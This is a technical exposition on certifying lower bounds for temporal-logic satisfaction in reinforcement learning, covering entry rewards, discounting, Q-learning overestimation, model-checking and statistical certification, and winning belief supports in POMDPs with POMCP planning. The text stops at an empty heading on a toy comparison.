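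Rewarding the agent once for each entry can also fail, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the only action in the start state leads to a winning state or a trap, each with probability ½. In the winning state, which is accepting, the agent can stay forever or go back to the start. The best satisfaction probability is ½. An agent that always goes back collects a first reward with probability ½, a second with probability ¼, and so on, for an expected total of 1. That total would suggest certain success, but the agent ends in the trap with probability one.

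### Soundness and tightness

A sound bound is tight if it lies close to the true satisfaction probability. With the whole region W, the bound from the entry reward is exact for the product. The previous section showed that a run satisfying □◇B enters W with probability one, so Pr^π̂(□◇B) equals Pr^π(T < ∞) for every π. The bound can still fall below the true probability in two cases. If the search stored only part of the region, some runs succeed without earning the reward. If the automaton has jumps, an agent outside W may jump too early and fall into the trap, even though its run in the world goes on to satisfy φ.

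Other sound bounds can be much looser. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each run by a number U that measures how comfortably the run meets its specification and is never positive for a violating run. If U* is the highest possible score, the satisfaction probability is at least E[U]/U*. Suppose that U* = 1 and that one policy succeeds with a score of 1 in 60 per cent of runs and violates the specification with a score of 0 in the rest. Another policy succeeds in every run with a score of 0.3. The bounds are 0.6 for the first policy and 0.3 for the second. Both are valid, but the second is far below that policy's true satisfaction probability of 1, and an agent that maximises the expected score would choose the first policy, which is worse. The paper notes this weakness for stochastic settings. The entry reward avoids it by giving the same reward for every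 success.

### What discounting does to the bound

If the agent discounts its reward, the value of a policy becomes

V_γ(π) = E^π[γᵀ; T < ∞],

where runs that never enter W contribute nothing. Since γᵀ is at most 1, V_γ(π) ≤ Pr^π(T < ∞) ≤ Pr^π̂(φ). The discounted value is therefore sound for every γ between 0 and 1, and nobody has to know anything about the environment to choose one.

The reward can still rank policies in the wrong order, as in any reach task. Suppose a careful policy enters W with probability 0.9 and a hasty one with probability 0.7. When they enter, the careful policy always does so at step 50 and the hasty one at step 5.

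| γ | Careful policy | Hasty policy | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.413 | Hasty |
| 0.99 | 0.545 | 0.666 | Hasty |
| 0.995 | 0.700 | 0.683 | Careful |
| 0.999 | 0.856 | 0.697 | Careful |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.900 | 0.700 | Careful |

All the numbers in the table are valid lower bounds. But at γ = 0.99, a learner that maximises the discounted value chooses the hasty policy and loses 0.2 in satisfaction probability.

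By soundness, a policy's discounted value never exceeds its entry probability. So if the best policy's discounted value is higher than the entry probability of every worse policy, no worse policy can overtake it. In the example this requires 0.9γ⁵⁰ > 0.7, which holds for γ above about 0.995. A finite MDP always has such a γ. Only the policies that choose one fixed action in each product state need to be compared, and there are finitely many of them, with discounted values that approach their entry probabilities as γ approaches 1. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a similar limit for a reward on accepting states. However, the learner cannot work out a large enough γ without knowing the environment.

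Experiments show the same sensitivity. Shao and Kwiatkowska, who also reward accepting states, tested several discount factors in a small grid world with a gate that opens at random. Their method learned the optimal policy with γ = 0.99 and 0.995 but not with γ = 0.9.

Another option is to change what the discount applies to. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) discounts successive visits to accepting states but not the steps between them. The agent receives the entry reward only once, so under this rule that reward is not discounted at all. The learner then needs a method that converges without discounting, such as Chang and Bansal's version of Q-learning.

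### Why a learned value is not a certificate

The bound holds for the true expected reward, which may be lower than the value estimated in training. An estimate of 0.85 at the start state therefore does not prove that the policy enters W with probability 0.85.

Q-learning's update rule gives a systematic reason to expect this. The algorithm updates its estimate for an action using the largest estimate among the actions available in the next state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains the resulting bias with a case in which all these actions have the same true value but the estimates contain errors. Taking the maximum then tends to select an action whose estimate is too high. If two actions both have a true value of 0.7 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the larger estimate is 0.75 on average. With ten such actions, it is almost 0.8. The update then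 passes the excess on to earlier states.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reproduced the effect by adding zero-mean noise to the estimates used in Q-learning updates. The learned values converged above the optimal ones. The same noise had little effect on SARSA, which averages over the policy's next action instead of taking the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate convergence rates for overestimates and underestimates, and found that the maximisation step can amplify the overestimates.

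Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to select the next action and another to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that Double DQN, the widely used neural-network version, only partly corrects the bias. Shao and Kwiatkowska also deliberately start all their estimates at an optimistic value, a common way to make an agent try every action, so an estimate that the agent has rarely updated may still be close to that value.

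The staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues produces an estimate designed to err on the low side. It counts how often each action led to each next state, then subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency. If the agent has played action a 1,000 times at s0 and landed in s5 800 times, the margin at 99 per cent confidence is about 0.051, so the algorithm uses 0.749 instead of 0.8. It starts with a value of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, then works backwards with these reduced probabilities, counting the probability removed by the margins as failure. If every reduced probability is below the true one, the result is a valid lower bound on the best probability of reaching the target. This requires enough trials of every action that matters. Ordinary value estimates have no such margins.

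### Certifying the policy with a model checker

If the transition probabilities are known, a program can compute the entry probability of the trained policy directly. Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions and leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. For a policy that depends only on the current product state, the chain moves from x to x′ with probability

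P_π(x, x′) = Σₐ π(a | x) · P(x, a, x′).

Let e(x) be the probability of entering W from x. Three rules determine it:

- e(x) = 1 if x is in W.
- e(x) = 0 if the chain has no path from x to W.
- Otherwise, e(x) = Σ_{x′} P_π(x, x′) · e(x′).

The second rule is necessary because, for a state that only loops back to itself, the third rule reduces to e(x) = e(x), which any value satisfies. In the seven-state example, a policy that always plays a at s0 has e(s0) = 0.8. If the agent still explores and plays b one time in twenty, e(s0) falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The program must therefore check the policy exactly as the agent will run it.

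*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) checks neural-network policies with COOL-MC, which connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. If a network selects an action that is not available in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so its result applies to an agent that follows the same rule.

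COOL-MC builds only the part of the MDP that the policy can reach. Starting from the initial state, it looks up the policy's action, adds the possible next states of that action, and repeats this for every new state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes this as the tool's main advantage for models too large to build in full. For the entry probability, the exploration can also stop at W. In the seven-state example with action a, this leaves only s0, s5 and h.

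One of Gross's experiments shows why such a check is useful even for a policy that looks nearly perfect. A large language model wrote the weights of a small network that had to satisfy a requirement about fuel reserves. The language model then edited the weights so that the network's choices would better match a list of optimal actions. Agreement with the list rose to 98.4 per cent, but the edited policy violated the requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and after one round of feedback the language model produced a policy that satisfied the requirement. A high share of correct actions is weak evidence of a high entry probability, because a single wrong action in a state that every run passes through can make every run fail.

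The computation is exact only up to numerical error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recall that a common rule for stopping an iterative solver can produce arbitrarily wrong results. A lower bound can avoid this problem if e starts at 1 in W and 0 everywhere else. Applying the third rule k times to the states outside W then gives the probability of entering W within k steps. Apart from rounding, this probability never exceeds the true value, so stopping early weakens the bound but does not invalidate it.

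A model checker can also evaluate the formula itself. Shao and Kwiatkowska built the Markov chain of each learned policy and used PRISM to compute its exact satisfaction probability. They noted that earlier work had judged such policies only indirectly, by their values or rewards. For the policy that plays a and then d, this check gives 0, while the entry probability is 0.8. Both results are correct, because 0 is the satisfaction probability of the trained policy alone and 0.8 is that of the trained policy followed by the stored one.

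### Certifying the policy with test runs

When the transition probabilities are unknown or the chain is too large, one can instead test the policy and count how often it enters W. No finite run can confirm that something happens infinitely often, but a finite run is enough to see the agent enter W. With the entry reward, the test only has to cover entry, and the offline proof covers everything after it.

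The trained policy stays fixed during the test, so every run has the same unknown probability p of entering W. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a general method of this kind, Deep Statistical Model Checking, in which the network chooses the actions while a program simulates the model. The test treats the network as a black box, so its size and structure do not matter.

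If p̂ is the share of n independent runs that enter W, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is much too high:

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to an accepted risk δ gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). The tester can then report p̂ − ε as a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose that 8,100 of 10,000 runs enter W and the accepted risk is 1 per cent. Then

ε = √(ln 100 / 20,000) ≈ 0.015,

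and the bound is 0.81 − 0.015 ≈ 0.795. With the switch to the stored policy, the agent satisfies the formula with at least this probability, at 99 per cent confidence. The confidence describes the procedure: if many testers repeated the whole test, on average at most one in a hundred would report a bound above the true value.

The required number of runs does not depend on the number of states, but it quadruples when the margin is halved. A margin of 0.01 takes about 23,000 runs at this confidence.

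Hoeffding's inequality is sound but not tight. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact distribution of the number of successes, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that its interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. For 8,100 entries in 10,000 runs, it raises the lower bound to about 0.801, which would meet a requirement of 0.8 that Hoeffding's bound misses. The gap is larger when failures are rare. If all 10,000 runs enter W, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 0.985 and Clopper–Pearson about 0.9995.

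Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model-checking tools use unsound confidence intervals, which are based on the normal distribution and are wrong more often than their stated confidence allows. The textbook version estimates its margin from p̂(1 − p̂). If all of 100 test runs succeed, the margin is zero and the lower bound is 1. But a policy that fails in 2 per cent of runs has a 13 per cent chance of succeeding in all 100. Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of 0.955 for the same data.

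The tester also has to decide when to give up on a run that has not entered W yet. Budde and colleagues explain that this is difficult in general, because the program must recognise that the run can no longer reach its target. Here the offline search has already identified states with no path to W, such as s2, s3 and h in the example, so the tester can stop a run that reaches one. For all other runs, the tester can set a limit of H steps in advance and count a run as a failure if it has not entered W by then. The test then measures the probability of entering W within H steps. This is at most p, so the bound remains sound, though a short limit makes it weaker.

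The runs must be fresh, because training episodes come from a policy that was still changing, and the final policy depends on how they turned out. The tester must also fix the number of runs beforehand. Budde and colleagues point out that checking the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks good enough is unsound, even if the interval would be valid for a fixed number of runs. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, lets the tester stop at any time, but its intervals are wider.

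A similar problem arises when a team tests several versions of a policy and reports only the best result. With twenty versions, it can split the accepted risk of 1 per cent equally among them. For a version that enters W in 8,100 of its 10,000 runs, Hoeffding's lower bound then falls from 0.795 to about 0.791.

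## Winning regions when the agent cannot see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. After each action the agent receives an observation, and many states may produce the same one. The agent's policy can depend only on past actions and observations, so it must make the same choice after two runs that look the same to the agent, even if they end in different states. The policies stored for the fully observed case do not meet this requirement, because they choose an action based on the product state.

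A robot is either in a corridor or at a charger. In the corridor it may be intact (state x) or damaged (state d), and it cannot sense which. At the charger (state g) it is always intact. If an intact robot drives, it reaches the charger with probability ½ and otherwise stays in the corridor. If it rams an obstacle, it becomes damaged with probability ½. A damaged robot stays in the corridor whatever it does. From the charger, either action takes the robot back to the corridor, still intact. The task is □◇g.

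### Beliefs and supports

The agent's belief b is a probability distribution over the hidden states. When the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / N.

Here Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a leads to s′, and N makes the new probabilities sum to one. Suppose the robot starts intact and rams once. Its belief then assigns probability ½ to being intact. If it drives and remains in the corridor, this probability falls to ⅓, because a damaged robot always stays there and an intact one does so only half the time. After n failed attempts to drive, the probability is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is below 0.001 for n = 10.

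The support of a belief is the set of states with positive probability. It stays {x, d} throughout these attempts, however unlikely x becomes, and changes to {g} if the robot reaches the charger. The agent can update the support without knowing any probabilities. If the support is Θ and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new support is exactly the set of states that can be reached from a state in Θ under a and can produce o.

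The product with the automaton works as before, but the automaton's state may now be hidden too. For example, an agent that cannot tell whether a hazard occurred also cannot tell whether the automaton is in its trap state. A belief is therefore a distribution over product states.

### What an algorithm can decide

Whether a policy can succeed with probability one from a belief depends only on the belief's support, and there are finitely many supports but infinitely many beliefs. The probability that a policy succeeds from belief b is the average, weighted by b, of its success probabilities from the individual states. This average is one only if the policy succeeds with probability one from every state in the support. The same policy, applied to the same observations, then also succeeds with probability one from any other belief with that support.

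In 2008, Baier, Bertrand and Größer, in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, proved that an algorithm can decide whether some policy satisfies a Büchi objective with probability one in a POMDP. They also proved that no algorithm can decide whether some policy satisfies it with positive probability. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, completed the picture by asking the same questions about policies with finite memory:

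| Question | Any policy | Finite-memory policies |
|---|---|---|
| Can □◇B hold with probability one? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Can □◇B hold with positive probability? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Can ◇□C hold with probability one? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Can ◇□C hold with positive probability? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Can either hold with probability at least λ, for a given λ between 0 and 1? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

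All the decidable questions in the table are complete for exponential time. The result in the last row also holds for simple reach tasks. Approximation does not help, because no algorithm can always tell whether the best probability of reaching a target is at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, even when one of the two is guaranteed.

One of the automata that Baier and colleagues use in their proof helps to explain the difficulty. As a POMDP, it is a machine with two working states, q and r, and an agent that observes nothing. If the agent waits in q, the machine moves to r with probability 1 − λ and otherwise stays in q. Waiting in r changes nothing. Pressing a button in r returns the machine to q, but pressing it in q destroys the machine. The task is □◇q. If the agent waits k₁ times before the first press, k₂ times before the second and so on, it succeeds with probability

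(1 − λ^k₁) · (1 − λ^k₂) · (1 − λ^k₃) · …

Let λ = ½. If the agent always waits ten times before each press, each press succeeds with probability above 0.999, but the probability that every press in the infinite sequence succeeds is zero. If it waits 11 times before the first press, then 12, then 13, and so on, the total chance of failure is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹³ + … = 2⁻¹⁰, so it succeeds with probability above 0.999. Starting with a longer wait brings this probability as close to one as desired, but no policy succeeds with probability exactly one. A policy with finite memory cannot keep lengthening its waits, so its probability of success is zero.

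The exact value of λ can matter too. Suppose the agent waits once before each of the first two presses, twice before each of the next four, three times before each of the next eight, and so on. Baier and colleagues show that this schedule has a positive probability of success exactly when λ is below ½. Their undecidability proof uses this dependence on λ.

Lower bounds below one can be certified in a POMDP with a Büchi objective, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that satisfaction with probability one is the only property that can be. The calculation for the lengthening waits certifies a probability above 0.999 for one machine. More generally, a finite-memory policy and a POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, so a model checker can compute that policy's satisfaction probability. The undecidability results rule out an algorithm that finds the best probability in every POMDP, but they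 don't rule out lower bounds. Winning with probability one is a convenient starting point because it needs no search over memory sizes.

### The common-policy problem

Knowing which states are winning under full observation is not enough to find such a bound. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the agent starts in s₁ and must visit s₂ or s₃ infinitely often. Under full observation there are two accepting end components, {s₀, s₃} and {s₂, s₅}. In {s₂, s₅} the agent wins by always playing a. In {s₀, s₃} it has to play c in s₀ and a in s₃, and playing c in s₃ leads to a dead end. But s₀ and s₃ produce the same observation, so an agent that can't tell which one it is in has no action that is right for both, even though each is winning under full observation.

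A reward of 1 for every state in an accepting end component does not account for this conflict. It makes actions a and c look equally good at s₁, although only c is optimal.

A winning support is a set of hidden states such that a single observation-based policy satisfies the objective with probability one from every state in the set. The set {s₂, s₅} is a winning support, but {s₀, s₃} is not. For the robot, {x} and {g} are winning supports, because an intact robot that always drives keeps returning to the charger. {x, d} is not a winning support, because no policy lets a damaged robot satisfy the objective.

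*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) gives two rules for supports. Any non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, since the same policy works for it. If one policy wins from two supports, it also wins from their union, but if the supports need different policies, the union may not be winning.

### The reward for a belief

The reward for a belief b has three cases:

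- It is 1 if the support of b is a winning support.
- If the support of b is not winning but contains winning supports, the reward is the largest probability that b gives to any one of them.
- In all other cases it is 0.

In another example by Zhou and colleagues, the agent may be in any of four states, s₃ to s₆. The policy that plays action a wins from s₃ and s₄, the policy that plays action c wins from s₆, and s₅ belongs to no winning support. Suppose the belief gives these states, in order, the probabilities 0.3, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.35. Playing a then wins with probability at least 0.55, and playing c with probability at least 0.35. The reward is the larger of these bounds, 0.55. No single policy wins from all three of s₃, s₄ and s₆, so the reward cannot be their total probability, 0.9.

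If every state produces its own observation, each support contains one state, and this becomes the entry reward of the fully observed case.

### Why the reward is a lower bound

The agent follows a policy π until some step T, when it decides to stop exploring based only on its past actions and observations. If it never stops, T = ∞. On stopping, it receives the reward R(b_T), picks the winning support Θ_T with the largest probability under b_T, and switches to the stored policy for Θ_T. It receives no reward at any other step, since repeated rewards could again add up to more than one. Let π̂ be the combined policy.

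Given everything the agent has observed up to step T, the hidden state has distribution b_T. It therefore lies in Θ_T with probability b_T(Θ_T), and in that case the stored policy succeeds with probability one. If the hidden state lies elsewhere, the proof counts the run as a failure. Averaging over all histories gives

Pr^π̂(φ) ≥ Pr^π̂(□◇B) ≥ E^π[b_T(Θ_T); T < ∞] = E^π[R(b_T); T < ∞].

As in the fully observed case, the first inequality holds because every accepting run of the product satisfies the formula.

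After the switch, the agent tracks the support as if the hidden state were certainly in Θ_T. If it then observes something that no state in Θ_T could have led to, that assumption was wrong, and the agent can return to exploring. Anything it achieves after that adds to the guaranteed bound.

The robot example shows how the reward changes while an agent follows a winning policy. After one ram, the belief assigns probability ½ to {x}, so the reward for stopping is ½. If the robot drives, it reaches the charger with probability ¼, where the reward is 1. Otherwise it stays in the corridor and the reward falls to ⅓. The expected reward after driving is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · ⅓ = ½, so a robot that commits to driving gains nothing by stopping later. An agent gains by continuing if it can find actions that shift more probability onto a winning support.

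Unlike the bound for a fully observed MDP, this bound can be far below the best satisfaction probability, as the machine with states q and r shows. From {q} or {q, r}, the agent must eventually press the button, but the machine may still be in q however long the agent has waited. From {r}, the agent can either press, which returns it to {q}, or wait forever. No support is winning, so the reward is zero everywhere, although some policies succeed with probability above 0.999. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between their bound and the true value to such cases, where every attempt has a small probability of failure.

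### Searching for winning supports

An algorithm finds winning supports by searching the belief-support MDP, whose states are supports. An action leads from a support to one successor support for each possible observation. If 20 states share an observation, they alone can form over a million supports. Exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Even for reach tasks, *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives a family of POMDPs in which every finite-memory policy that wins with probability one, randomised or not, needs exponentially many memory states.

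Zhou and colleagues reduce the number of supports before they search. They first compute the accepting end components of the product as if the agent could see its states, and keep only supports that contain at least one state from these components. This works because the states a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one, regardless of what the agent can see. If the run succeeds, that component is accepting, so eventually every support along the run contains a state from an accepting end component. The discarded supports may include winning ones that only lead to the kept supports, like s5 in the seven-state example. The bound is still valid without them, but the planner has to find the path from them to the kept supports.

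Their algorithm then finds the maximal end components of the reduced belief-support MDP. For each component E, it applies up to two tests:

1. If some support in E consists entirely of accepting states, it certifies every support in E as winning.
2. Otherwise, it builds an MDP whose states are pairs (s, Θ), where Θ is a support in E and s is a hidden state in Θ. If every pair is winning in this MDP, it certifies every support in E.

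The pair test is sound. Suppose the agent chooses at random among the actions that keep the support in E, which it can do without seeing s. Every pair has a path to an accepting state, so by the earlier argument about repeated chances, the agent visits accepting states infinitely often with probability one.

The robot example shows that the test for an entirely accepting support is unsound. Under full observation, {x, g} is an accepting end component, so the reduction keeps the supports {x}, {x, d} and {g}. These form a single end component because ramming leads from {x} to {x, d}, driving can lead from {x, d} to {g}, and either action leads from {g} to {x}. Since g is accepting, the algorithm certifies all three supports. If the robot starts intact or damaged with equal probability, its reward is 1, but its best satisfaction probability is ½.

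The proof that Zhou and colleagues give for this test argues that the agent must visit {g} infinitely often because the supports are strongly connected. That is true in the belief-support MDP, where each transition has a positive probability at every attempt. In the POMDP, the observations depend on the hidden state, and a damaged robot never observes the charger. The pair test detects the problem because there is no path from (d, {x, d}) to an accepting state. An implementation can therefore restore soundness by always using the pair test. (If every support in E contains only one state, the problem cannot arise.)

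The pair test has its own weakness because it accepts or rejects E as a whole. It rejects the robot's component because of {x, d}, and so misses the winning supports {x} and {g}. Rabin pairs cause a similar difficulty in the fully observed case. Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds all components in which every support is winning, but the robot example shows that a winning support can lie outside all of these components and be unable to reach any of them.

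A complete search starts with all supports as candidates and removes them in rounds, like the nested loops for a fully observed MDP. Each round allows only actions that cannot lead to a support outside the current candidates. The search keeps a candidate Θ if, for every hidden state s in Θ, some path of allowed actions leads from (s, Θ) to an accepting state and continues for at least one more step. It removes the other candidates and repeats until nothing changes. For the robot, the first round removes {x, d}. Ramming at {x} is then no longer allowed, but driving is, so {x} and {g} remain.

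All the supports that remain are winning, by the same argument about random choices. The search never removes a winning support, because a policy that wins from Θ with probability one can only lead to supports from which it still wins, and it has a path to an accepting state from every hidden state in Θ. The search by Baier and colleagues also pairs hidden states with supports, but it first reduces the problem to a reach task.

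### Growing the region from simple policies

Junges and colleagues study reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal with probability one and never enter a forbidden state. They aim to find as many winning supports as possible without building the belief-support MDP. Their method gives the problem to a solver, a program that searches for variable values that satisfy a list of constraints.

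The variables describe a policy that depends only on the current observation. They also describe the set of hidden states the policy can reach and assign each of these states a number called a rank. The constraints require that the policy allow at least one action for every observation, that every possible successor of a reached state also count as reached, and that no reached state be forbidden. Every reached state that is not a goal must also have a possible successor with a lower rank, so each reached state has a path to a goal. When the solver finds a solution, all the reached states that share an observation together form a winning support.

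But many tasks need memory. In Junges and colleagues' example of a small maze, the agent can sense only which neighbouring cells are open, and cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same. An agent that may be in cell 6 or 8 has to go north first and later go south from cell 7 to reach the goal, so a single action for this observation cannot work. The solver can, however, find a simple policy that wins from cells 1 and 5. The method adds this policy as a shortcut, an action that leads straight to the goal from states where the policy is known to win and to a forbidden state from all others. With the shortcut available, the solver finds a policy for {6, 8}. Each new policy can serve as a shortcut for later ones, so the combined policy may use far more memory than any of its parts.

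The region is valid after every round, so a designer can stop the search at any time and still have a sound reward. To save space, the program stores only the largest winning supports, since all their subsets win too. Junges and colleagues report that the method handles POMDPs with billions of supports, while a symbolic search of the belief-support MDP generally could not avoid the exponential growth. However, the method's search may end before it has found every winning support. Allowing the policies more memory makes the search complete but much slower.

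They also present the belief-support MDP as an equivalent form of the reach-avoid problem, but the robot is again a counterexample. If the goal is to reach the charger once, {x, d} wins in the belief-support MDP but not in the POMDP. The solver-based search avoids this flaw because its ranks apply to individual hidden states.

A construction by Baier and colleagues could extend the solver-based search to Büchi objectives. It adds a goal state to the POMDP and changes the transitions so that every step from an accepting state leads to the goal with probability ½ and otherwise continues as before. A policy that visits accepting states infinitely often with probability one has infinitely many chances to reach the goal, so it does so with probability one. If a policy has a positive probability of visiting accepting states only finitely often, it also has a positive probability of never reaching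 the goal. The Büchi problem and the new reachability problem therefore have the same winning supports among the original states.

### When a support needs more than one action

Zhou and colleagues define a winning support using a policy that assigns one fixed action to every support. This is too restrictive when two indistinguishable states need different actions and a wrong choice does no harm. Suppose a charger is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. Each attempt to open the correct door succeeds with probability ½, and trying the wrong door has no effect. The support stays the same until the agent succeeds, so a policy with one fixed action per support tries the same door forever and reaches the charger with probability ½. An agent that alternates between the doors, or chooses one at random each time, reaches it with probability one.

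A policy based on the full belief can also win without randomising. One such policy always tries the more likely door, and the left one when the two are equally likely. If the agent tries the left door and fails, the probability that the charger is on the left falls from ½ to ⅓, so the agent tries the right door. If that fails too, the probability returns to ½, so the agent goes back to the left door and continues alternating.

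Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, describe the same effect in a game where an opponent secretly picks one of two starting states. Repeating one action appears to win if we look only at the graph of supports, but the opponent can pick the state in which that action never works. The player can win by alternating between two actions.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that if a Büchi objective can be satisfied with probability one, a policy that maps each support to a random choice of action is enough. Zhou and colleagues instead fix one action for each support. They rely on a lemma from *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) that for every randomised policy in a POMDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well. But that deterministic policy may depend on the whole history, as the alternating one does. The pair test correctly certifies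 the support with the two doors, and the bound is valid if the stored policy randomises or takes the permitted actions in turn. If it repeats a single action, the agent still receives a reward of 1 but succeeds with probability ½.

### When the automaton has to guess

The jumps of a limit-deterministic automaton cause a different loss, because the agent may no longer see when it is safe to jump. Suppose the task is ◇□a, the world moves to a permanent a-state with probability ½ at each step, and the agent observes nothing. The formula holds with probability one whatever the agent does. But if the agent jumps just before step t, there is a probability of 2⁻ᵗ that the world has still not reached the a-state at that step, in which case the automaton enters its trap state. If the agent never jumps, the automaton never accepts. No policy wins in the product with probability one, so the agent has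 no winning support to start from and earns nothing by stopping at the start.

A planner can recover most of this loss by waiting. Once the agent has jumped, almost all of the belief's probability is on a state from which the automaton accepts forever, and the reward is almost 1.

Waiting does not always help. Suppose the world moves at the first step to a permanent a-state or a permanent b-state, each with probability ½, and the task is ◇□a ∨ ◇□b. The formula again holds with probability one. If the automaton has one jump for a and another for b, the agent has to choose between them without knowing which state the world is in, so the best probability in the product is ½. The best probability for the formula is therefore ½ higher than in the product, whereas Zhou and colleagues assume the two are equal, as they are under full observation. The lower bound still holds, because it requires only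 that an accepting run of the product satisfies the formula.

For this task, the problem can be avoided with another automaton that jumps only once and then accepts if a holds at every later step or b does. An agent that jumps after the first step succeeds with probability one. But no general translation can remove the loss. If an algorithm could turn every question about ◇□C in a POMDP into an equivalent one about a Büchi objective in another finite POMDP, we could decide whether ◇□C can hold with probability one, which Baier and colleagues proved undecidable. Tasks such as □◇charger ∧ □¬hazard have a deterministic Büchi automaton, so they need no jumps and avoid this loss.

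Keeping the settle objective and searching for winning supports directly does not work either. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol construct a POMDP with six states that the agent cannot tell apart, two of which it must visit only finitely often. After every step the agent could be in any of the six, so the support never changes. If the agent always plays a, always plays b or chooses between them at random with fixed probabilities, it visits the two bad states infinitely often. Alternating between a and b succeeds with probability one, but the agent has to remember its last action because the support does not show which action to play next.

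Restricting the search to finite-memory policies makes the problem decidable again. Such a search would certify ◇□a in the world with the permanent a-state, where every policy wins. But the policy may need a lot of memory, since the proven upper bound for a settle task with n hidden states is 2⁶ⁿ memory states, or 2⁶⁰ for a POMDP with ten states.

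## Planning with the belief-based reward, and what the experiments show

The belief-based reward gives a value to each belief at which the agent might stop, but the agent still has to find actions that lead to a high-value belief. Zhou and colleagues search for these actions with a modified version of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), an algorithm that simulates many possible futures before each real action. Silver and Veness introduced POMCP in 2010, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, for models too large to solve in full. They tested it on problems including a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

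### How POMCP searches

POMCP builds a tree of histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. For each history h, it stores the number N(h) of simulations that passed through h, their average return V(h), and a collection of particles, each of which is a possible hidden state. If 300 of 1,000 particles are the same state, the collection represents a belief that gives that state probability 0.3.

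Each simulation starts from a particle drawn at random from the current belief. For every action, a simulator supplies a next state and an observation. As long as the simulation stays inside the tree, the algorithm chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where ha is the history h followed by a, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions that the algorithm has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the tree, the algorithm adds one node and continues with a rollout, which usually consists of random actions up to a depth limit. It then updates the averages along the path. After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average in the real world, discards the branches that do not fit what it observes, and searches again.

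The particles also replace Bayes' rule. After a real action, the algorithm draws a particle, simulates the same action, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. This requires a simulator but no explicit probabilities. In a long run, however, the algorithm may have no particles left in states that are still possible. Silver and Veness suggest creating new particles by adding noise to existing ones.

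They proved that for a finite horizon the averages converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations goes to infinity, provided the agent knows its true belief. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) proposes a corrected exploration bonus that gives a probabilistic guarantee after finitely many simulations, but Zhou and colleagues use the original bonus.

### Making commitment an action

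Standard POMCP rewards individual hidden states, but the new reward depends on the whole belief. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute the exact belief support from the history and store it in every node of the tree. Estimating the support from particles would be unreliable, because if a state has probability one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 particles misses it about 37 per cent of the time. The sampled states might then form a winning support when the true support is not winning, and the planner would wrongly give a reward of 1.

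If a simulation reaches a node whose support is certified as winning, it ends with a return of 1. If the support is not winning but contains winning supports, the planner adds an action "commit to Θ" for each winning support Θ. This action ends the simulation with a return of 1 if the particle is in Θ and 0 otherwise, so its average return approaches the probability of Θ under the belief. In the earlier example with states s₃ to s₆, the best of these actions has an expected return of 0.55, equal to the belief's reward.

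Commit actions compete with ordinary ones under the same selection rule. Zhou and colleagues show why this matters with a belief that gives s₀ probability 0.8 and s₁ and s₂ probability 0.1 each, where {s₁} is a winning support. Committing to {s₁} immediately certifies only 0.1. If the agent first plays a, the belief changes to 0.08, 0.73 and 0.19, and committing to {s₁} then certifies 0.73. Suppose c = 1 and the planner has tried the commit action 50 times, with an average of 0.1, and action a 950 times, with an average of 0.7. The selection rule scores them at about 0.47 and 0.79, so the next simulation plays a.

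A simulation returns 0 if it hits the depth limit before reaching a winning support or committing, so a search that is too shallow makes the agent undervalue its options. Rewards are not discounted. The automaton's jumps are also actions, and each one changes the automaton state of every member of the support at once. When the agent chooses a commit action in the real environment, it switches to the stored policy for that support.

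The printed pseudocode returns from a commit action before updating that action's count and average, which matters to anyone reimplementing the algorithm. The program evidently does update them, since the log of the toy run shows an average of 0.797 for a commit action.

### The toy comparison

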